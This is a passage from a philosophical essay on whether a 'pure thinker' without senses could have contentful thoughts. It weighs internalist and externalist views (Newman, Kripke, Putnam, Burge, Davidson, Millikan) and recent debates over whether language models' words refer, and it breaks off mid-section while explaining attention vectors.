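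The philosopher David Lewis later defended a view close to the one Newman rejected. According to Chalmers' *Revelation, Humility, and the Structure of the World*, Lewis rediscovered Newman's problem while discussing a similar argument by Putnam. Lewis answered that a structural description is about only *natural* properties and relations, which are roughly those that mark real similarities between things. For example, having a certain mass is natural, but being either a fish or a chair is not.

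Lewis' answer would help a pure thinker, because the thinker would not need to perceive anything or even have the concept of naturalness. If "taught" is more natural than the strange relation in the second interpretation, then T means "taught", whatever the thinker believes. Exact duplicates would still share their contents as long as the same properties are natural everywhere. But the answer doesn't distinguish between equally natural candidates. The law *q* = *r* × *s* still fits both forces and voltages. It also gives up the idea that inference alone fixes what a thought is about, because that now depends partly on how the world divides into kinds.

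Carnap had tried a similar restriction, to "founded" relations, which Chalmers calls a can of worms. Chalmers prefers to keep some concepts that are not purely logical in the description, especially those of laws, causes and experiences. These make the description informative, because three pebbles always stand in *some* relation with a given pattern, but a law of nature need not connect them. The pairs (*p*, *q*) and (*q*, *r*) don't determine what would happen to *q* if we moved *p*. In the lecture, he also counts the concept of one thing holding in virtue of another as basic, which excludes further artificial relations.

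A pure thinker can use this solution only if it already has the concept of a law. If the symbol LAW gets its content from inference alone, it can be swapped like any other symbol. Newman can then say that *some* relation among the pebbles has whatever formal features the thinker ascribes to laws.

Chalmers suggests that *cause* may be a *revelatory* concept, so that anyone who has it can know by reflection what it picks out. This is plausible, and it would explain why it is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for "cause", but it does not explain how a thinker comes to have the concept. If two duplicates both think about causation, it could be because they are both acquainted with it, or because their inferences alone are enough to fix what they think about.

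The thinker's own reasoning might give it the concept of a cause. Newman concluded that we must directly understand at least one relation between unperceived events, which he called "causal proximity", and that we presumably know it first from neighboring perceptions. An introspective pure thinker has no perceptions, but it has neighboring thoughts. When one step of a proof leads it to the next, it might be aware of one thought *producing* another. But it might be aware only that one thought comes after another, which would give it a concept of time but not of a cause.

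### Plus and quus

Perhaps we should expect trouble with thoughts about the physical world. Chalmers' main example of a pure thinker does only arithmetic, but Kripke's puzzle about rules raises a problem even there. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has worked out fits quus as well as plus. Their disposition to answer "125" when asked for 68 plus 57 doesn't solve the problem, because any finite thinker will make mistakes or give up when the numbers become large enough, and we can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only beyond that point. So nothing the thinker does, or would do, seems to make its symbol PLUS mean plus.

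The judgment that one plus one is two is true whether the thinker means plus or quus. But the proof that there are infinitely many primes adds one to the product of a list of primes, however large that product is. With Kripke's limit of 57, the proof fails for the list 2, 3, 5 and 7, because their product is 210, and 210 quus 1 is 5, which is already on the list. So a thinker who understands that the proof works for every list does not seem to mean quus.

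Chalmers makes a similar point when he says that we can define addition using the concepts *integer* and *successor*, where the successor of a number is the next one. The usual definition has two rules:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Quus breaks the second rule. Since 56 quus 56 is 112, the rule requires 56 quus 57 to be 113, but it is 5. So a thinker who accepts both rules for all integers means plus, as long as it already means *successor* by S and *integer* by INTEGER. A skeptic can invent a deviant meaning for S, just as Kripke invented one for PLUS. Chalmers responds by putting *integer* and *successor* in the first tier, where he expects to find relations that, like successor, continue correctly to infinity without our checking each step.

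But this leaves open how those two concepts get their content. They are structural concepts, and Chalmers offers only two options for these, intellectual acquaintance and structural inferential roles. He grants that the inferential option will face some of the standard problems for inferentialism. His simplest case of pure thought therefore depends on the least developed part of his theory. In the address, he puts both logic and mathematics in the second tier, so he can't use this answer to Kripke there.

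Some indeterminacy may be harmless in arithmetic. The even numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on also form an endless series, and a thinker's basic rules for S are just as true if S means "add two". Its symbol for one would then stand for two, and its symbol for two for four. "One plus one is two" still comes out true, and so does every other theorem. One could reasonably hold that arithmetic is about the pattern that all such series share, and that the thinker has therefore missed nothing. That view doesn't help with quus, which changes which sums are true, or with a hypothesis about the laws of nature, which is supposed to be about one world in particular.

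### AND-gates and English*

Critics of language models have used versions of these arguments. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue mainly that the models lack the intentions that meaning requires. They also reply to the view that inference could supply meaning, at least for logical words. They grant for the sake of argument that a model uses "and" as the rules of logic prescribe, and compare the model to an AND-gate.

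An AND-gate is a circuit component that outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. We can take 1 and 0 to represent true and false, but they could just as well represent high and low voltage, or bright and dim. The pattern of inputs and outputs alone does not make the component about anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "and" means *and* only if it connects things that already have content.

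The gate is ambiguous even if we know it represents truth-values. Suppose that 1 represents *false* and 0 represents *true*. The output is then false only if both inputs are false, which is the rule for "or". Chalmers' argument that AND can only mean "and" avoids this because it assumes that the thinker is making inferences, and that inferences are supposed to preserve truth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that this assumption matters. But the comparison shows only that content cannot *begin* with logical words, not that language models lack content. To show that nothing else in the model has content, Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on their argument about intentions.

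They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. They say a model trained on this community's text, with everything else kept the same, would plausibly learn the same weights as a model trained on English. The model would therefore be insensitive to what the words mean.

The text would not obviously be the same. Suppose that in English* "summer" means winter, "winter" means summer, and every other word keeps its meaning. People would then write about skiing in the summer, and a model trained on their text would learn different weights. To keep the text the same, we would also have to change the meanings of "skiing", "snow" and "January", and then those of "white", "cold" and the names of mountain villages. Eventually we would have to reinterpret nearly the whole language in a way that preserves its structure, as we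 did with Ana, Ben and Cem.

We can define such an interpretation, but it is hard to say what would make it the right one for a community that lives in our world. Its members would say "It's snowing" whenever we do, so a child growing up among them would hear the same sentences in the same situations as a child here. If the model cannot learn what "snow" means because its training would have been the same in either community, the child seems to have the same problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the child has the right concepts and intentions, but then English* adds little to their main argument.

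Twin Earth is a more realistic case. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there could have written the same books as people on Earth, even though their word "water" referred to XYZ. A model could plausibly learn the same weights from either library. This is consistent with Chalmers' view that what "water" refers to depends on the surroundings but its narrow content does not.

### Could ants have written this?

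Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, imagines two communities in very different worlds. For simplicity, he treats a language as a one-to-one pairing of concepts with words, ignoring synonyms and words with several meanings. The model learns only how likely each word is in each context.

A community of intelligent ants could share none of our concepts but have just as many. Nissani argues that the ants' words could also follow one another with almost exactly the same probabilities as ours. Because words are arbitrary, the ants could even use the same ones. A model trained on our text would then have no way to determine whether its words are about our world or the ants' world. Nissani concludes that the model cannot understand what any of its words mean.

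He supports both possibilities with the maxim that whatever exists is possible. This works reasonably well for the first, because our own set of concepts shows that a set of that size can exist. It doesn't work for the second, because the statistics of our text show only that our concepts can produce such text, not that a set containing none of them could.

The ants' libraries would have to contain, word for word, our proof that there are infinitely many primes. Their word "not" would have to behave like ours in that proof and everywhere else. An inferentialist will say that a word which behaves like "not" everywhere means *not*, so the ants would share at least one of our concepts, contrary to the supposition. Nissani's argument therefore assumes that inferentialism is false for structural concepts, which are the ones a pure thinker depends on. The argument is more convincing for concepts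 like *red*, since a family of sounds could have the same pattern as the colors.

Even if Nissani is right about the ambiguity, the model's words could still mean something. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) accepts that inferences alone do not determine what a word refers to. But it adds that human reference is plausibly subject to some indeterminacy too, on a smaller scale, and few people conclude that humans never refer to anything.

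### Matching shapes

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, takes a more favorable view of what models can get from text. He distinguishes *inferential* semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to one another, from *referential* semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. He then identifies five positions in the literature:

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | What reference depends on |
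|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | |
| 2 | Yes | No | |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | The structure of the model's internal states |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | The history of the words in a community |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots | Feedback from people |

Piantadosi and Hill hold the second position. Søgaard suspects that most defenders of the first would accept the second if pressed, because models are too small to memorize their training text and so have to learn how words relate to one another.

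Søgaard rejects the fifth position because of a case in which training on feedback happens to change nothing. On that position, the chatbot would refer to things and the original model would not, although the two networks are identical. He finds this absurd, but Oscar and his counterpart are also identical inside and refer to different liquids. Søgaard holds a sixth position, which combines the third and fourth. For example, internal structure may determine what color words refer to, while names depend more on a community.

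The third position bears most directly on whether structure can determine reference. A language model represents a word as a list of numbers, which we can think of as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. We can measure how close two words *u* and *v* are by the angle between their arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Researchers have aligned such spaces for two languages by their shape alone, without any example translations, and then extracted a bilingual dictionary. Others have found simple mappings from the spaces of language models to those of image models and to recordings of brain activity.

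These results suggest that real languages are harder to permute than the example with three people. If many ways of matching English words to French ones had preserved the shape equally well, the method could not have found that "dog" goes with "chien".

Søgaard also replies to Newman, whose result depends on our freedom to choose any relation that produces the right structure. In a language model we have no such freedom, because the measure of distance is fixed. This is a good reply as far as the model is concerned, and Newman agreed that describing a structure with respect to a *definite* relation is informative. But someone still has to say which relation among actual dogs, wolves and cats the distances correspond to, and we are as free to choose that relation as before. Søgaard adds that the relations in a model are interpretable. However, they are interpretable to *us*, so this can't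 be what gives the model's states their content.

Søgaard has a better answer in a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On this theory, a correspondence between a system's states and the world gives those states content only if it directly explains why the system succeeds at what it does. An arbitrary list of pairs doesn't explain that success. Søgaard cites studies in which models did better on various tasks the more closely their spaces matched those of other languages or of databases of facts. This gives us some reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation of a model to a permuted one. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that what counts as a direct explanation depends partly on our preference for simple explanations, and that this preference should not determine what a system's states are about.

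Søgaard claims evidence only for what he calls *weak* referential semantics, a match between the model and some other representation of the world, such as a set of images. *Strong* referential semantics would relate the model to the world itself. A pure thinker has no images or other perceptual representations to match its thoughts against. If we met one, we could perhaps match its concepts of number and cause with ours and translate its proofs, but that would rely on the content of our own concepts. We would still need a theory of structural concepts to explain how its thoughts had any content before we arrived.

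## Externalist objections to thinking without a world

If a thinker's inferences cannot determine what its thoughts are about, its surroundings may have to. Strong externalists hold that every thought depends on the thinker's surroundings in this way, even the thought that one plus one is two.

Chalmers replies briefly to these objections that Putnam's examples work for *water*, but similar ones are hard to construct for "two" or "plus". He accepts that a person's grasp of any concept, even *two*, can depend on their community if they defer to it, as Burge's examples suggest, but this doesn't show that thinking about two must depend on a community. So he says these examples leave "untouched" the intuition that a solitary thinker without senses might think that two plus two is four.

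No externalist seems to have published a direct reply to Chalmers' address. The best case against pure thinkers therefore comes from older work by Putnam, Burge, Donald Davidson and Ruth Millikan. The address does not discuss Davidson or Millikan, whose main arguments do not rely on Twin Earth.

### Brains in a vat

Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) begins with an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw anyone, so Putnam denies that the line depicts him. He thinks that images and words in the mind likewise don't stand for things by their own nature, and he calls the view that they do a "magical" theory of reference.

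He then imagines that all sentient beings have always been brains in a vat. A computer sends impulses to their nerve endings, so they seem to see trees and to talk to one another about them. The vat arose by chance. Putnam argues that because the brains have never had any contact with trees, their word "tree" does not refer to trees. It may refer to something in their shared hallucination, or to the features of the program that cause the hallucination. Similarly, their word "vat" does not refer to real vats. So if they think "We are brains in a vat", they are wrong, because they are not in anything their word "vat" refers to.

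Putnam's premise, weak externalism, is that we cannot refer to *certain kinds* of things, such as trees, without causal contact with them or with things we could use to describe them. A similar premise about everything would wrongly imply that we cannot refer to the number two, since nobody has causal contact with it. Putnam also says that it would be absurd to deny that the brains are conscious and intelligent, since they work just as ours do. So the beings he describes can think, though not about trees.

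The brains are not pure thinkers, since they have inputs and rich sensory experience. The ant is a bigger problem for Chalmers, because it revives the doubt about whether a sealed machine could really be proving anything. Putnam makes a similar point about two machines that can hold a convincing conversation but have no sense organs and cannot act. He says that they would go on fooling each other even if the rest of the world disappeared, and that their talk of apples is therefore no more about apples than the ant's line is about Churchill.

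But apples, again, are the kind of thing that a thinker seems to need contact with to think about. An arithmetical thinker also does more than the ant, which makes only one lucky mark. The thinker can add numbers it has never added before and correct its mistakes, and Putnam thinks that having a concept is partly an ability to use signs correctly. This doesn't solve Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus, but contact with trees and apples wouldn't solve it either.

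### The patient's community

In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Burge then imagines a second community for the patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient's body, his pains and the words he hears are all the same, right up to the day he tells the doctor about his thigh. But here the word "arthritis", as doctors use it and dictionaries define it, also covers various ailments outside the joints.

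According to Burge, the second patient probably has no beliefs about arthritis. No word he knows means arthritis, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. The two patients are internally alike but believe different things.

Critics usually reply in one of two ways. Some accept that the community determines what "arthritis" refers to, but add a second kind of content that the two patients share. Others say that the patient has his own concept of arthritis and that what he told the doctor was true. Wikforss, in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, finds neither reply very attractive and criticizes the thought experiment itself.

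If Burge's thought experiment works, it also works for some mathematical concepts. Suppose a student believes that 1 is a prime number but would give up this belief if a teacher corrected her. Some mathematicians counted 1 as a prime until the early twentieth century. In a community that still did, the same student would be right, and by Burge's reasoning she would have a different concept of prime number.

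But this student relies on other people. A solitary thinker might count a number as prime if exactly two numbers divide it, which excludes 1. Another might count a number as prime if nothing divides it except itself and 1, which includes 1. They have different concepts because they follow different rules, and moving them to other communities wouldn't change their concepts, since neither defers to anyone. This supports Chalmers' distinction between concepts that *can* depend on deference and concepts that must.

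### Alone in a world without water

Burge comes closest to strong externalism in *Other Bodies* (1982). He allows that the Twin Earth argument may apply only to some attitudes, but says his 1979 arguments suggest that facts about the individual alone can explain "virtually no" attitudes.

Burge imagines Adam, who knows little about the nature of water, in a world with no water and no other speakers. Adam may be under the illusion that both exist. Burge asks how Adam could have acquired the concept of water rather than the concept of another liquid that looks and tastes the same. He also asks why Adam's beliefs should be true in a world with H2O and false in one with XYZ, or vice versa. Nothing in Adam's world provides an answer, so Burge concludes that Adam has no beliefs about water.

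Arithmetic is different because one plus one is two in every world. Quus is a rival to plus, but learning what the liquid in a thinker's environment is made of would not tell us which of the two it means.

It is harder to say how a pure thinker could acquire the concept *two*. But Burge objects that Adam knows too little for anything to favor water over other candidates. In a note, Burge grants that a precise enough thinker could introduce a notion like *water* without contact with water, as scientists do when they anticipate a chemical kind before its discovery. A thinker that has mastered the rules of arithmetic is not ignorant about numbers in the way Adam is about water.

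### Burge on mathematics

Burge's later statements are easier to reconcile with a pure thinker. *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011), a handout that collects his definitions, quotes him as claiming only that "many" mental states depend on relations to a wider reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he says that his thought experiments rely on our not knowing everything about "an empirical subject matter", which does not include numbers.

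In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge distinguishes causal relations to the physical environment, relations to other people, and relations of "veridicality", or successfully representing a subject matter. He says that relations of veridicality are dominant in determining the nature of our beliefs in logic and mathematics. So Burge can be an externalist of a kind about arithmetic without holding that a thinker needs senses, because being right about numbers does not obviously require seeing or touching anything.

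Two of his principles apply to every thinker. One, which the handout quotes from a 2010 book, is that a thinker can represent a subject matter only if some of its states represent it correctly. An arithmetical thinker could meet this condition by getting its sums right, but that doesn't explain how its states came to be about numbers.

The other principle concerns *de re* beliefs, which are directly about a particular thing, such as "that red sphere". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge claims that a being with purely conceptual beliefs must also have de re ones. This would rule out pure thinkers if only perception could supply de re beliefs, but Burge has allowed for nonempirical cases since he first wrote on the subject in 1977. His later definition requires an ability to attribute something to the object without inference. A pure thinker might have this ability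 if it knows, without inferring it, that two comes after one.

### Swampman and the second speaker

Davidson goes further than Putnam or Burge. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles.

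Davidson says that Swampman cannot *recognize* his friends, because it has never met them. He also says that it cannot mean "house" by the sound "house", because it did not learn the word in the right setting. These claims are plausible, but they concern only some thoughts. Davidson goes further and says he does not see how Swampman could mean anything at all or have any thoughts. This last view is strong externalism, and the story alone gives us little reason to accept it. If someone asks Swampman for 68 plus 57, it will work out the answer and may correct a slip on the way, which looks very much like thinking about numbers.

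Davidson gives his positive reasons in other essays. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argues that to believe anything, one must understand that beliefs can be false. A man who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised, because he notices the difference between what he believed and how things are. Davidson thinks we get the idea of how things are from communication, where two speakers compare their responses to a shared world.

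Davidson compares this to measuring distance. A person bolted to one spot can tell the direction of many objects but not how far away they are. Someone who can look from two places can work out the distance by triangulation. He thinks our sense of an objective world needs a similar triangulation between two creatures and the things they both respond to.

He later used the same picture to explain what a thought is about. When a dog salivates at the sound of a bell, the causes include the bell, the vibrating air and the dog's eardrum. Nothing about the dog alone seems to make this a response to the bell in particular. If a second creature also responds to the bell, and each responds to the other, we can pick out the bell as the common cause of their responses.

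This second argument doesn't directly apply to arithmetic, since the number two isn't part of the causal chain from a bell to an eardrum. Davidson would answer that nobody can have only arithmetical thoughts, because beliefs come in large networks that include beliefs about one's surroundings. That may be true of children, but he would need a further reason to extend it to every kind of mind.

The argument about error does apply to arithmetic. Chalmers replies that "two" has no Twin Earth case, but that does not answer someone who thinks that a solitary being has no idea of truth. A better reply is that one can judge that seven is prime without having any thoughts about beliefs. Davidson denies this, but a solitary thinker might also discover error by itself. Suppose it multiplies 17 by 6 and gets 112, then adds 17 six times and gets 102. If it looks back and sees that it carried a five instead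 of a four, it has found that something it took to be true was false.

A follower of Davidson could say that 102 is just another response, and that nothing in the thinker makes it correct. But a second speaker's answer of 102 would also be just another response, and two people can make the same mistake. Davidson admits in *Rational Animals* that he cannot show that communication is the only source of the idea of objective truth. He says only that he has no idea how else we could arrive at it.

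### Content from a history of selection

Millikan's theory, *teleosemantics*, explains content by biological function. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. Taking cover helped their ancestors survive only when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even when the beaver that made it was mistaken.

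A thought can have a function even if it has never occurred before. When a chameleon sits on a surface whose exact pattern no chameleon has ever met, its new skin pattern still has the function of matching the surface, because matching explains why the mechanism that produces these patterns survived. A mechanism for forming beliefs can give new beliefs their functions in the same way.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), three years before Swampman, Millikan considered an exact double of a person that forms when molecules come together by accident. She said the double would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes, because it has the wrong history. This is a strong form of externalism because it rules out beliefs about arithmetic as well as beliefs about water.

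Chalmers' reply does not answer Millikan's argument either. She offers a theory of what beliefs *are*, somewhat as a chemist offers a theory of what water is, rather than appealing to an intuition about the double. She can therefore accept that the double seems to have beliefs. In Chalmers' terms, a history of selection is a candidate for the hidden essence of thinking, and he would need a separate argument to reject it.

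Burge provides part of such an argument in the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, where he objects that biological functions explain practical abilities, while the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". His point seems at least as strong for mathematics. It is easy to see how the ability to count could have helped our ancestors, but much harder to see how the truth that there are infinitely many primes could have.

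Teleosemantics also has trouble telling mathematical thoughts apart. The splash can mean danger because danger is only sometimes present. But seven and eleven are always prime. If a creature succeeds whenever seven is prime, it also succeeds whenever eleven is prime, so we cannot tell which belief it has by asking which condition explains its success. To distinguish the two beliefs, Millikan would have to appeal to the functions of their parts.

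Kripke's puzzle is easier for Millikan. In a 1990 paper, she discusses male hoverflies, which chase females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. Most of the possible angles may never have come up. Still, she argues that the general rule, rather than one with an arbitrary exception for untried angles, explains why the males' ancestors caught females. In the same way, a mechanism that survived because it added correctly would have the function of computing plus, not quus. History thus favors plus over quus in a way that Chalmers' theory cannot easily match, though one can object, as Egan does to Shea, that this result depends partly on our preference for simple explanations.

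### Accidents and training

Even if Millikan is right, pure thinkers may be possible. On strong externalism, every thought needs a relation to the world, but this rules out pure thinkers only if that relation has to be made through the senses.

Suppose engineers build ten thousand sealed machines with no inputs. They open them and keep those whose states follow one another like the steps of a valid proof in arithmetic. They copy these with small random changes, scrap the rest and repeat this many times. The remaining machines have been selected for correct arithmetic, although none has ever sensed anything. On a theory like Millikan's, their states could be about numbers, while an exact copy formed by lightning would have no thoughts because it would lack this history of selection. Training a neural network by adjusting its weights after each error is a similar process. Millikan also allows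 artifacts to get functions from their makers' purposes.

None of the four philosophers discussed exactly this kind of being, so some of the verdicts below are inferences from their views:

| Philosopher | Which thoughts need relations to the world? | Could an accidental arithmetical thinker think? | Could a designed or trained one think? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | Some, such as thoughts about trees | Probably, since his accidental brains are intelligent | Probably, if it can use its symbols correctly |
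| Burge | Most, but in mathematics mainly the relation of being right | Unclear | Perhaps, without senses |
| Davidson | All | No | Only if it communicates about a shared world |
| Millikan | All | No | Yes, if its history gives its states the right functions |

Of these views, only Davidson's clearly excludes every pure thinker. A pure thinker/talker might have a better claim to thought on his view, because it has people to talk to. But it cannot perceive the objects they talk about, so it shares at most their words.

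### Judging a being unlike any we have met

Burge imagines keeping a person the same inside while changing their community, and concludes that their thought would change. We could make a similar comparison with a stone, which weighs about six times as much on Earth as on the Moon, so its weight depends on its surroundings. Far from every planet and star, it would weigh almost nothing but still have the same mass. Someone who had only compared the readings on the two scales could not know this without a theory of what the scales measure.

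The arthritis case likewise shows that some thoughts vary with the thinker's surroundings, but it does not show whether anything would remain without any surroundings. An internalist thinks narrow content would remain, as the stone's mass does without gravity, while a strong externalist thinks there would be no thought at all, just as there is no weight without gravity. Changing the patient's community cannot settle the disagreement, because he has a community in both versions of the story.

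Swampman has no past, but it has a body and a world to respond to, and philosophers still disagree about whether it thinks. A pure thinker is even less like the people whose thoughts we know how to judge. Davidson later wrote that he generally distrusts thought experiments about what we would say in conditions that never arise, and that he bases his externalism on our actual practice. His caution also applies to Chalmers' intuition about the solitary arithmetician, because we learned to attribute thoughts to creatures with bodies, pasts and companions, and have never had to find out which of these thinking requires.

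## Whether training text connects a model's words to things

Externalism is a difficulty for pure thinkers because it ties thoughts to surroundings that they lack. In the debate about language models, however, several philosophers use it to support the view that a model's words may refer to things. People wrote about water for centuries before any model learned the word "water" from their texts. If a word's reference depends on this history, and not on what each user has seen or touched, a model that learns the word may also acquire its connection to water.

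This idea could support three claims: that the text a model produces has meaning, that the model itself refers to things, and that the model thinks. A photocopy of a letter has meaning, but the photocopier doesn't refer to anything or think. A pure mathematician that never put its proofs into words would think without producing any text. The argument from sensory grounding, as Chalmers states it, is about thinking, while most of the arguments below are about text.

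### One false sentence about Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen answer the objection that a language model's words cannot refer to anything. According to the objection, the model receives only *forms*, or strings of symbols, and forms alone do not determine what the symbols refer to.

Their main example is a logic student named Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and later texts a friend that Peano proved this, though it was Kurt Gödel who did. Luke has told his friend something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is false and describes Gödel instead. If ants happened to leave tracks in the shape of the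 same sentence, the tracks would not be about anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke, unlike the ants, refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it leads back, speaker by speaker, to Peano himself. Luke never met Peano and knows little about him. He wrongly believes that the name leads back to whoever discovered the proof, but its actual history determines the reference. A model trained on the same article has also received a name with this history, so having access only to forms does not show that its words cannot refer.

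This removes an objection but doesn't show that the words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. One might require members to draw some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but language models learn connections between words better than anything else. One might also require an intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention would have to be undemanding, because small children refer to things without ever thinking about reference.

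### Speakers in isolation

Chalmers relies on the same idea when he says that a pure thinker/talker on Earth and its duplicate on Twin Earth would use "water" for different liquids. The twins take in the same sentences, but the people who wrote them drank H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. He adds that if language models can refer at all, there is no obvious reason why their surroundings could not determine what they refer to in the same way.

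The "if" is important because we cannot assume that a language model has any thoughts. A thinker/talker thinks and understands language by definition, so the history of the word "water" only has to determine *which* liquid it is thinking about.

Mandelkern and Linzen's example of Izzy has the same limit. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would presumably agree that he can also refer to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and we take for granted that he wants to get out. Someone who thinks language models have no desires or beliefs can accept that Izzy refers to things and still deny that the models do.

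### What a system is for

As Mandelkern and Linzen note, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models. He reasons that a system's function limits what it can represent. A medical chatbot's job is to diagnose people correctly, so it needs internal states that carry information about rashes and headaches. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, only had to continue text, so Butlin thinks it needed only information about words. It could correctly answer that Richard I was king of England before John by storing which sentences are common, without representing any kings.

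Butlin argues that a chatbot could share our concept of a headache without ever having had one. If it calls a pen mark a "tattoo" and stops when the user corrects it, its concept of a tattoo depends on other people's usage, as the patient's concept of arthritis does in Burge's example. The chatbot could also keep track of headaches through what its users tell it, as someone who cannot recognize a curlew, a wading bird, can keep track of curlews through a friend who recognizes them.

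The two kinds of system are now harder to distinguish, because developers make chatbots by training language models further. Butlin's claim about language models is also open to question. The best way to predict what a doctor will write next may be to represent the patient's illness, since the illness is partly why the doctor writes it. A system trained only to predict words could therefore still benefit from information about illnesses.

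Butlin's argument comes closer to a conclusion about thinking because it is about the system as well as its text. He also requires that the system be able to recombine its concepts. For example, if it can represent that an ankle is swollen and a calf is red, it must be able to represent that the ankle is red and the calf is swollen. He argues that chatbots *could* meet these conditions, but this is not evidence that any particular chatbot does.

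### Where the information came from

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) propose a theory of reference that does not require a system to have beliefs or intentions. They suspect that the usual theories are too closely modeled on human beings. We can think of a person's beliefs about Peano as a file labeled "Peano". They hold that the file is about whoever is the main causal source of the information in it, even if much of that information is false. Similarly, they hold that a system can denote the main causal source of a set of information it received in training.

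Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise two objections. One is that not every effect represents its cause. A sunburn, for instance, is caused by the sun but does not refer to it. This seems right, so Cappelen and Dever need to explain what makes something in a model information about an object rather than merely an effect of it.

The other objection assumes that a model has only one vector, or list of numbers, for the name Muhammad, which is true only of the model's first step. Because millions of people share the name, the argument goes, the vector either has no main source or has somebody famous as its source, such as the boxer. In the second case, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

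### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies to Mandelkern and Linzen. He uses "naïve externalism" for the view that a word's history determines its reference, and argues that history alone cannot determine it.

He starts from the idea that we explain why one thing happened *rather than* another. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. If John had untreated syphilis and José did not, that difference explains why John got paresis and José did not. John's syphilis would not explain why he got paresis and another untreated patient didn't, because both had syphilis.

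The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since people on Earth never came across XYZ. But it does not explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because wherever there was H2O there was also oxygen. Someone who pointed at a lake and named the stuff in it would also have been pointing at oxygen, so an original act of naming does not explain it either.

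Ostertag considers whether we could rely on chemists, who apply "water" to pure samples of H2O and not to pure oxygen. But chemists use the word more loosely when they ask for a warm water bath than when they run an experiment sensitive to isotopes. The rest of us would somehow have to defer only to the right uses.

This is a good argument against the theory that causal contact alone is enough for reference, but it is less clear that it counts against models in particular. The people who introduced "water" presumably had the liquid they drank in mind, and later speakers can take over the word without solving the problem again. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's training text has a history of *referential* use, which already includes what those people had in mind.

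Kripke thought that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must *intend* to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag accepts that a model's text could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if borrowing does not require them, but he has doubts about both.

### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that borrowing does require an intention and that models have none. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. This person got the name from the same people as someone who uses it for the emperor, but the two uses differ because the speakers intend different things.

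Another argument uses ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners would naturally interpret her sentence in a way that makes it true. They conclude that her intention determines which kind of bat she is talking about. They extend this to all words, arguing that any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language and that only a speaker's attitudes connect it to one meaning.

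On their account, Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal, and a thought containing this concept must explain why she says "bat". The intention does not have to be conscious. The question about language models is therefore largely empirical. It depends on whether a model has internal states that distinguish the two kinds of bat and explain what it writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the way the models work rules out such states, but some of their technical premises are doubtful.

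### Does a model have only one "bat"?

The first premise is that tokens are often not words or even meaningful parts of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that dividing text into tokens loses information about the units of meaning. But with the method they describe, joining the tokens normally recovers the text, so the network still has the information it needs to work out where the words are. Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that people listening to speech have a similar task. For example, "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it".

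The second premise is that each token has a single vector, so "bat" has the same one whether it refers to an animal or a piece of equipment. This is true when the token enters the network. But each layer then updates the vector with information from other tokens, by a process called *attention*. In simplified form:

new vector = old vector + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

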